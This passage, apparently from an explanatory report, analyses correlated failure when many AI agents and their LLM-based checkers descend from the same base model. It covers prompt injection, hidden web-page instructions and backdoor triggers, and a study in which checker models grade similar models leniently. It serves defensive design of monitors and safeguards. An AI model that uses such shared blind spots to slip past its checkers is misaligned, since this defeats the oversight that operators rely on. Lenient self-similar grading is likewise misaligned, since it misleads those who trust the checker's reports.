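If these conditions are independent across systems, about 7 or 8 of the 100 cause harm when the base is flawed, and the chance that 60 do is practically zero. But if either all the systems or none receive the attack, and the same is true of permissions and safeguards, there is a 4 percent chance that about 75 fail together. Both cases average three failures overall. Common ancestry is therefore most dangerous when systems also have the same exposure, permissions and safeguards.

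The number of models exposed at once depends on the type of flaw. To jailbreak 100 chatbots, someone has to send the prompt to each of them. An instruction hidden on a popular web page, or a backdoor trigger that occurs in ordinary text, could reach many agents without further effort. Financial markets also give many systems the same information at once. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), misleading information made prices stray five to seven times as far when language models took part as when all the traders were random. Using models from more providers didn't remove the main cause, because the models reacted to the information in similar ways.

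Agents at different companies can have similar permissions because many companies use the default settings of the same agent software. Safeguards can also be similar when companies use one language model to check another and both descend from the same base. In the example with q = 0.4 and r = 0.75, the chance that an agent and an unrelated checker both have the flaw is 0.3², or 9 percent. If they share a base, the chance is 0.4 × 0.75², or 22.5 percent. If a failure requires five models to miss the problem, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2 percent if they are unrelated and 9.5 percent if they share a base.

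*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows that sharing a base never lowers the chance that k models all make the same error. If q_B is the chance that a model built on base B makes the error, the chance that all k models make it is the average of q_B^k over possible bases when they share a base, and the kth power of the average q_B when they have separate bases. The paper adds that repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally repair a blind spot that comes from the base.

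Models used as checkers also tend to grade similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Llama got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41 percent. Across nine checkers, models more similar to the checker got higher marks even after the team controlled for accuracy.

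A checker from another lineage is therefore a better choice, but its developer's name is a poor guide to how independent it is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate a system's diversity. A company could run known attacks on both the agent and the checker and count how many succeed against both. Safeguards that don't rely on a language model, such as a fixed limit on payments or a list of permitted web addresses, don't inherit the flaw.
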